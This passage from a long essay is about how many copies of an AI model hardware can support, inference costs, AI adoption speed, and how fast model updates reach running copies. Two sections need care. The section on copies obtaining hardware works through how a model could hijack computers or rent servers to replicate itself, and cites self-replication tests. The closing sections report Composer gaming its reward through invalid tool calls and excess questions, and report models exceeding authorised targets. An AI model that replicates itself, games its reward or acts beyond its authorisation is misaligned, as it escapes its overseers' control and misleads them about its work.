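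The choice of measure matters just as much for the cluster in the formula, which produces 5.8 million tokens a second, or 500 billion a day. That matches the thinking of about 2.1 million people, partly because copies can work day and night. At the rates GPT-5 needed on METR's tasks, the same tokens replace only 60,000 to 600,000 people, without accounting for input.

### When each task needs more computing

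The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that heavy use of inference could greatly reduce the number of copies. A model might match a human expert only by producing very long chains of reasoning for each task. If it needed 100 times as many tokens per task, a cluster that could otherwise have done the work of 580,000 experts would do the work of 5,800.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's reasons for expecting this burden to last. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on for part of their progress, helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Unlike training, long outputs cost the developer money every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

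According to Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, a team led by Yoo Min-soo at the South Korean university KAIST found that an agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much processor energy as an ordinary chatbot response. Exploring several solutions at once took less than half that energy and raised accuracy from 67 to 82 per cent. An inefficient method of inference can therefore waste much of the hardware that would have run other copies.

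Part of the rise in computing per task comes from giving models larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more computing on a task of the same size. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens on a project that also takes a person 100 times as long, its hardware can still replace the same number of people. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on an unsustainable rise in inference.

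In its reply to Ord, Epoch accepts that using a new ability can be expensive at first but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because smaller models learn to match larger ones, models reach answers in fewer tokens, and new chips do more for the same money. In Epoch's example, which uses the fastest rate, a programming job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch also doubts Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning because it relies on slopes taken from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers.

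Epoch's reply also has limits. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Even if costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a 100-fold cost disadvantage takes two to three years to disappear. A hospital that wants a proven model can wait that long, but a developer who wants the newest model to do research on its successor needs many copies at once, while each is still expensive. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the first months after a new ability appears, and Epoch's for the years that follow.

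### Prices per token and per task

Prices give some evidence of how quickly the burden falls. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though by different amounts for different tasks. But a customer pays for a whole task, so the cost is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

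and the two parts can move in opposite directions. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach a score of roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token from the newer model cost more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which includes both parts. They found that this price had fallen very fast on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also note that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the best available performance can cost more even as last year's performance gets cheaper.

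The price of an ordinary job is harder to measure because two runs of the same job can use very different numbers of tokens. Lee cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model could not predict its use in advance. A firm therefore faces much more uncertainty about how many copies it can afford than the price per token suggests.

### How fast chips and power are growing

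The limit on copies rises as manufacturers deliver more and better chips. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Capacity to run agents has recently grown faster. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 4.6 times, while the chips' eight-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. The difference comes largely from Nvidia's newer chips, whose memory suits long contexts.

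*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same estimate, explains why the pace may slow. Each Nvidia GB300 processor has eight times the modelled capacity of an H200, but the next model, the VR200, should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The estimates describe what the hardware could do with well-suited software, and in a check with Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure.

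Memory chips are the hardware in shortest supply. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI processors, makes up 63 per cent of the processors' component costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Lee reports, citing the manufacturer Micron, that it takes about three times as many silicon wafers to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. Micron has already sold most of next year's output under contract and expects supply to tighten over the following two years. Agents increase demand for memory because they mostly reread stored context. Downing's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and people for 1.4 trillion.

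Copies also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City. That is roughly 670 watts for each H100 equivalent, or 320 megawatts for the 480,000 that Epoch counted at OpenAI. Shared among 7 million digital workers, 320 megawatts is about 46 watts each. If the number of workers is nearer the low end of Epoch's interval, each needs 800 watts. Even then, electricity would cost little compared with a human wage, but operators need enough of it in one place. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so most of the money has to be spent before the first copy starts work.

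Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many copies future hardware could run at once. They calculated how many processors manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each processor could serve. The result was between 33 and 171 million agents with today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The limit depends greatly on which model people want to copy, since the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro.

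Whether hardware will limit the number of copies also depends on demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It expected a shortage, with the largest models reserved for the most valuable work and everyday users moving to smaller ones. Li and Bye consider the possibility of a surplus. If companies used only a fifth of the planned computing for paying customers, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices to use all of it. Leading developers' annual revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. If demand grows more slowly than the hardware, some chips will have no paying work, and the number of useful jobs will limit the number of copies.

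### Whether copies could obtain hardware by themselves

All these estimates assume that people buy the hardware and decide what to run on it. Sotala instead estimated that a digital mind that took over other people's computers could make 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that it could break into no more computers than the best human hackers of the time, that personal computers had become 100 times as powerful, and that one mind needed 10¹³ operations a second.

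The 12,000 probably comes from his other figures. He cites a volunteer computing project in which 290,000 machines together performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.4 billion each. A machine 100 times as powerful would perform 340 billion. The largest network of hacked computers he cites had 350,000 members, and that many of these machines would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough for 12,000 minds. But another study he cites found that such networks rarely had more than a few thousand effective members. With 3,000 machines, the same calculation gives only about 100 minds.

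Today's models need less arithmetic than Sotala assumed but much more memory. At 10 tokens a second, Kimi K2.6 needs about 6.4 × 10¹¹ operations a second, a sixteenth of his figure. But Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB. If each hacked computer had 16 GB of memory to spare, one set of weights would need 98 computers, and 350,000 computers could hold about 3,600 sets. Each token would also have to pass through all 98 machines in turn. If each transfer over the internet took 20 milliseconds, a copy would produce one token about every two seconds. The machines could work on several conversations at once, but each would still be very slow. A small model could fit on a single home computer, though it would be much less capable.

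A copy would do better on a data-centre server, where eight processors can hold K3 and exchange data quickly. It would need money and an account to rent one, and access to the weights to run the same model. In 2025 tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the individual steps of copying themselves, but not reliably enough to spread on their own in the real world. The models had particular trouble passing identity checks and keeping new copies running. Developers have released much more capable models since those tests.

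If a model could do all the steps, the cost of hardware would still limit how many copies it could run. Suppose the eight processors rent for $4 an hour each and serve 48 agents, as in LMSYS's test. Each agent then costs about 67 cents an hour. An agent that earned $2 an hour could pay for itself and two more. The copies could keep multiplying until their earnings fell to the cost of the hardware, or until the company that owned the server closed their account.

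## The view that people and organisations set the pace

A copy that has a processor to run on still needs someone to give it work, use what it produces and answer for its mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these human steps will determine how fast AI changes the economy, and that the change will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they don't expect the effects to be small. They intend the argument to hold however fast AI research goes.

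### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in use, which may require changes to firms, customs and laws. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

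Copying mainly speeds up delivery. A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but each of them still has to find a use for it and change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to turn thinking on automatically.

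Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the type of network behind language models. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would happen only after somebody had suspected the infection. The European Union's AI Act and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further requirements.

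Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt how much copies could learn by working in many places at once. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so developers have to try out and correct their products in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Where firms or the law also keep data private, copies working in different firms could learn things that nobody is allowed to pool.

Some knowledge also takes time to gather. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because developers could let the cars drive in harder conditions only after the cars had proved safe in easier ones. Medicine and economic policy need trials on people, which societies will not speed up because a computer can analyse the results faster.

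The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that expects very fast AI progress, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because their software learned too little from each example, and that future systems may learn more. This is a good argument that cars could learn to drive faster, but developers would still have to show that a car that learned in ten hours rarely crashes.

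Identical copies make that kind of testing faster. To be 95 per cent confident that a car crashes less than once in a million miles, testers need about three million miles without a crash. A thousand cars with the same weights can cover that distance by driving 3,000 miles each, and the result applies to all of them, whereas a test of one human driver gives an insurer little information about the next. But an update changes the weights, so the testers may have to start counting again.

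### How American factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who dates Edison's first central generating stations, in New York and London, to 1881. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, a summary of David's research. Electricity's share of factory power was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

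The delay was partly due to price, since electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Factory owners also had buildings and machinery designed for steam or water power, which still worked and were not worth replacing. In these factories, one engine turned long shafts that drove the machines through belts. Many owners added electric motors to this system, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines.

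The large gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor. They could then put the machines on one floor, in the order the work passed through them, and stop one department without shutting down the rest. The buildings cost less because their walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929, the difference was more than 5 per cent a year.

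David and Wright attribute only part of this to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the hourly wage, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. The new layouts and labour practices reinforced each other, so it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

A firm that gives all its employees a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that added electric motors to its old shafts. The comparison is weaker on timing, because factory owners had to wait until their buildings and machines wore out, whereas a digital mind can work through the computers a firm already has. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) draws a similar contrast, noting that language models go directly to individuals, who find their own uses for them. Adoption has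 also generally become faster over the past century, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households, and the telephone took about six. Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, even if firms again have to reorganise before they see the main benefit.

### Hiring a copy instead of installing a machine

Patel, who imagined firms made entirely of copied workers, thinks AI shouldn't be compared to machinery. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says that pointing to slow adoption is "cope" for abilities the models lack. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and that a sufficiently general AI could do the same. In the discussion below his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes says many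 economists wrongly apply their intuitions about equipment to such an AI. He compares it to a growing population, which produces more of almost everything and also buys more.

Firms routinely hire people without redesigning the workplace, because the new employee does most of the adapting. A new accountant reads the firm's files, asks colleagues how they do things and remembers the answers. Patel expects a copied worker to do this faster, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and take on the skills of the AI workers already there. Employers often find it hard to judge applicants, and a bad hire is expensive. A firm copying a worker it has already tested would face much less of this risk. Patel thinks firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers if they existed.

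This reply holds only if the worker can learn a job from ordinary instruction and experience. Patel thinks current models can't, and gives an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's job includes many other small judgements that change from day to day. Training a model for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a new human assistant could learn them from a colleague's explanation.

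In *Learning on the Job*, an agent gained only a little from its own notes. This fits Patel's expectation that models would need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

An employer also has to know which tasks it can safely leave to the worker, and exam results aren't enough to show this. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law more than the skills lawyers use with clients. If people have to check every copy's work, and each supervisor can check ten copies, a million copies would need 100,000 supervisors.

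The worker would also need permission. Byrnes's immigrants can start quickly in many jobs, but a surgeon usually has to wait until a regulator recognises her training. A copied surgeon would need similar approval, access to patients' records, and someone who accepts liability for errors. A regulator might act sooner if the copy had better abilities, but would still have to make the decision.

If Patel is right that missing abilities are the main obstacle, adoption should speed up greatly once models can learn a job, whereas it should stay gradual if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations are the main obstacle. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests testing this earlier by measuring how well skills that models learn cheaply from games and simulated tasks transfer to messy real tasks such as booking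 flights. Good transfer would mean that a copy needs little extra training for each workplace. Cotra adds that outsiders can't measure this well because they don't know what the models were trained on.

### Adopters who don't wait for their institutions

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace and many of them don't ask their employers first. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can immediately ask a chatbot what is missing from a treatment plan.

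Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The 12 and 76 per cent figures are too far apart to measure the same thing. Neither shows how many decisions AI changed, which matters more than how many doctors have used it.

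The AI Futures Project's stronger point is that the companies developing AI know how to use it, face little regulation of their own research, and can use a new model before anyone else. The steep rise in OpenAI researchers' spending on AI during 2026 fits this account. If AI speeds up research inside a few companies, it could become far more capable while most hospitals and factories are still considering last year's version. The group expects the resulting superintelligence to help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy.

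Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both sides could be right about the next few years, since AI companies could adopt AI quickly while hospitals adopt it slowly. The two sides disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI could then make hospitals move faster, and nobody can test that yet.

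### How quickly programmers change models

Programmers who already use AI change models much faster than a hospital changes its procedures. The marketplace OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one standard interface, so switching may take little more than changing the model name in a program's requests. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's daily figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to track three model releases.

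| Release | Demand for the new model | Demand for other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 February | Rose quickly above that of comparable models | No obvious fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | Rose quickly | Fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious change for rival models |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Rose quickly but stayed below three other models | No obvious fall |

In each case, demand jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks, though it could keep growing slowly after that. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the weakest, because the data end 17 days after its release and the first version was free but limited each programmer's use.

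Fradkin also found that popular apps use several models at once. In two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second. These are totals for each app, so they don't show whether individual users mix models or simply prefer different ones. Not everyone chose the model with the better test score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Pro and, without its thinking mode, scored 60.4 per cent against 72.9 on a coding benchmark, yet more people kept using it. Fradkin suggests that it may have had strengths that benchmarks miss, a better-known brand or a closer fit with the coding tools.

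OpenRouter's customers are not typical. The data leave out some popular apps, including Cursor, and people who use ChatGPT directly. They over-represent programming and role-play with invented characters. People who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models probably find it easier to switch models than a bank that has built its software around one supplier.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens to see whether users stay with a model. It grouped users into cohorts by the month they started using a model, and counted how many were active in later months. Most cohorts shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and about 40 per cent of each group were still using the model in the fifth month. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and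 later returned.

In Fradkin's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook comparable models soon after its release, but Aubakirova and colleagues found that every cohort of its users shrank quickly. A model can therefore gain a large market share while few of its users come to depend on it.

Aubakirova and colleagues think users stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build their software and habits around it, which makes switching hard. This is plausible, but the researchers saw no prompts or answers, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had such problems. The researchers work for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their data have the same biases as Fradkin's. Someone who moves from OpenRouter to buying the same model directly from its developer would also look like a lost user.

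### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of the wider public find that most people have tried AI, but far fewer use it every day. Figures for firms vary greatly.

| Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users worldwide, as cited in March 2026 | People who use language models each week | 800 million to 1 billion |
| Individuals, May 2026 | Use generative AI at work or in private | 62% |
| Surveyed organisations, 2025 | Use AI | 88% |
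| Surveyed organisations, 2025 | Use generative AI in at least one part of the business | 70% |
| US firms, Census Bureau question | Use AI | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 |

The first row comes from the lecture that the Australian Treasury published. The 62 per cent comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly 90 per cent of those users use AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, so daily users make up roughly 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. Two surveys show the share of people who use generative AI in their jobs rising towards 50 per cent, while a third survey shows it falling.

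The two figures on organisations come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also says that their use of AI agents is still at an early stage. The Census figure may be much lower because most American firms are very small, and because an organisation can count as a user when only one department has tried AI. Neither percentage measures how much of a firm's work AI does.

The Census series is more useful for judging speed, because the question is the same each time. The share rose four points in eight months, or six points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, or by spring 2029 if the share instead kept growing by the same proportion. Either would be much faster than the forty years electricity took, but the time it takes to install a copy barely affects either date.

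Comparisons with earlier technologies depend on what researchers count. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that such figures don't measure how much people use the technology. They cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. At both ends of that range, an hour with AI is worth about 25 per cent more than an hour without it, so the total gain is small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

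The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, giving the example that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Estimates of value give this some support. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion twelve months earlier. The median value per user tripled, so the growth seems to come from existing users getting more out of AI as well as from new users.

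### Why more code has not meant as many more products

Software should show the effects of AI early, because programmers were among the first to adopt it and their work is already digital. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests, the code changes programmers submit for review, doubled. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent.

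One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and prepare it for customers. If coding takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

A rise of 180 per cent makes k equal to 2.8. Releases then rise by 30 per cent if s is about 0.36, meaning that coding used to take a little over a third of the time. At that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is an illustration, since nobody has shown that the other steps stayed the same. Programmers may also have written more code for each release, or code that they later threw away.

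Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their guide that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier software had already made them efficient. In competitive fields, more output may not be worth more. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and better filings, for example, the court still decides one case.

Users can switch models quickly even though output changes this slowly. When the users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they had already decided to use AI, connected it to their tools and learned what to ask. They could switch within weeks because they were using the new model for the same work. But the new model could increase the number of finished products only by improving the part of the work it did. In the example above, a firm that also halved the time spent on everything except coding would release about 2.2 times as much software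 as before AI, compared with 1.3 times if it changed nothing else. To do that, it might have to change who approves a release, how it tests software and what it asks its programmers to do.

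## How fast an update reaches the copies already running

Programmers can switch to a new model within weeks because its developer has already trained it, tested it and loaded it onto servers. A developer repeats these steps to improve a model already in use. It collects data and trains new weights, checks that they are no worse than the old ones, sends them to the processors running the copies, and decides which users get them first. Sending the weights takes by far the least time.

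| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new weights to running copies | Kimi K2, inside a training cluster | 1 to 53 seconds, or several minutes from disk |
| Collecting users' responses, training, testing and releasing | Composer, Cursor's coding model | About 5 hours |
| Adding safeguards before the first release | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days |
| Replacing a version that OpenAI withheld | GPT-6.1 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra | Nearly 2 months |
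| Moving other companies' software off an old version | GPT-5 | 6 months from notice to shutdown |

### Sending the weights

The best measurements of weight transfer come from reinforcement learning, where some processors run copies that attempt tasks and others use the copies' scores to adjust the weights. The running copies need the new weights after each adjustment, and much of the hardware can sit idle until the weights arrive, so engineers have good reason to shorten the transfer by even a few seconds.

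The usual way to update running copies is a broadcast, in which a few processors collect the complete weights and send all of them to every processor that runs the model. But engineers split a large model across many processors, so each one keeps only its own part and discards the rest. All the machines also have to take part at the same time, so one slow machine delays the others and one failed machine can stop the transfer.

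In a direct transfer, each training processor sends a receiver only the part it needs, writing it straight into the receiver's memory without involving that machine's main processor. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, from April 2026, compares this method with the broadcast on Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3 with one trillion weights. The update took 53 seconds by broadcast, with only eight of the 256 training processors sending data, and 7.2 seconds by direct transfer, with all of them sending. The direct method needs about 32 GB of extra main memory for each training processor. It doesn't help small models; one with 9 billion weights took 0.7 seconds either way.

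LMSYS's program pauses the copies, replaces their weights and lets them continue. If a public service did the same, a user might notice an answer pause for a few seconds, and the rest of the answer would come from the new weights.

Other teams have reached similar speeds. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues report updating Kimi K2 in 7.53 seconds. They stored the model at two bytes per weight, which makes the file twice as large as LMSYS's. They calculate that their method would take at least about 5 seconds on the same hardware. LMSYS lists a program from the AI search company Perplexity that takes about 1.2 seconds but is much more complex. Loading the weights from disk instead takes several minutes.

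Moonshot AI reports on the PyPI download page for its transfer program, *Checkpoint Engine*, that updating Kimi K2 across thousands of processors takes about 20 seconds. The number of copies made little difference in its tests, because machines in a broadcast can pass the data on to one another. Updating 16 processors took 14.4 seconds and updating 256 took 16.0. Moonshot recommends broadcasting when all the copies need an update at once. It uses direct transfer when new copies start up while others are answering requests, so that the busy ones aren't interrupted.

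These figures all come from clusters with very fast links between processors, whereas a worldwide service runs in data centres that may be thousands of kilometres apart. At 10 Gbit/s, Kimi K2's weights would take about 13 minutes to reach each data centre, and the machines there could then share them in seconds. An operator who controls all the machines could probably finish the transfer within an hour or so, though a careful one would replace a few copies first and watch them for a while before replacing the rest.

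### Learning from users within hours

Cursor's coding assistant has the fastest published cycle for learning from users and sending the result back to them. Its first version of this cycle trained Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, its expected score is

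0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

The training calculation works properly only on people's responses to the weights that Cursor is currently training. Each time those weights change, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new responses before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

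The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. This helps programmers who find unwanted suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the model learned to write better code.

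Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle in March 2026:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, for example when someone keeps an edit or complains about it.
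3. The training program adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own tests to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. If the transfer takes 7 seconds, it accounts for about 0.04 per cent of the cycle.

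Composer's cycle is a slower, practical form of the pooling Hinton describes. A lesson from one user's session can affect every user's copy later the same day, but only if it is common enough to influence an update based on billions of tokens. A correction that matters only to one firm will have little effect. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

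Cursor gave some users an updated Composer 1.5 and compared them with users of the earlier version. With the update, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor is reporting on its own product and does not give the number of users or a margin of error.

The company chose which results to publish, which is probably a bigger weakness than chance. Assuming that 80 per cent of edits stayed in the code before, a difference of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 10,000 independent edits in each group, and Cursor's traffic is far larger than that. Another weakness is that users may have complained less partly because they got their answers sooner.

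### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer's training also rewarded behaviour that Cursor didn't want. Cursor originally discarded any session in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad results.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

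Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they complain when they don't get what they asked for. This is true when an assistant stops editing code, but less so when a user accepts a subtle error and discovers it a month later, long after the model was rewarded for it in a five-hour cycle.

The time people take to respond also limits how short the cycle can be. Most users now react to Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. If a copy worked for a week before anybody judged the result, learning from it would take at least a week, however quickly Cursor trained and sent out new weights. This kind of learning may get slower as digital minds take on longer jobs.

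### Why a new flagship takes weeks or months

Jain wrote that most other companies give users a new model only as part of a named release every few months. OpenAI's releases in 2026 show that testing and staged rollouts take up much of that time. Before it released GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI had its own staff and outsiders try to make the model misbehave, and collected comments from nearly 200 early-access partners. It then released the model to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model came later to the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it, because API use required different safeguards.

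GPT-6 Astra took longer because OpenAI could not rule out that it had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on the company's risk scale. OpenAI announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and expand testing and security before any release. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

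OpenAI required safeguards to prevent attackers from using Astra to break into well-protected systems. It also required safeguards to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took without authorisation, both inside the company and when customers used it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and the API to follow over the coming days. The September release came 27 days after the August announcement, but that period included some development as well as testing.

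OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what a user had authorised or at explaining what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test for this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model tested without its usual safeguards, went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time. Developers test each update again because a good result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even when the two have nearly the same name.

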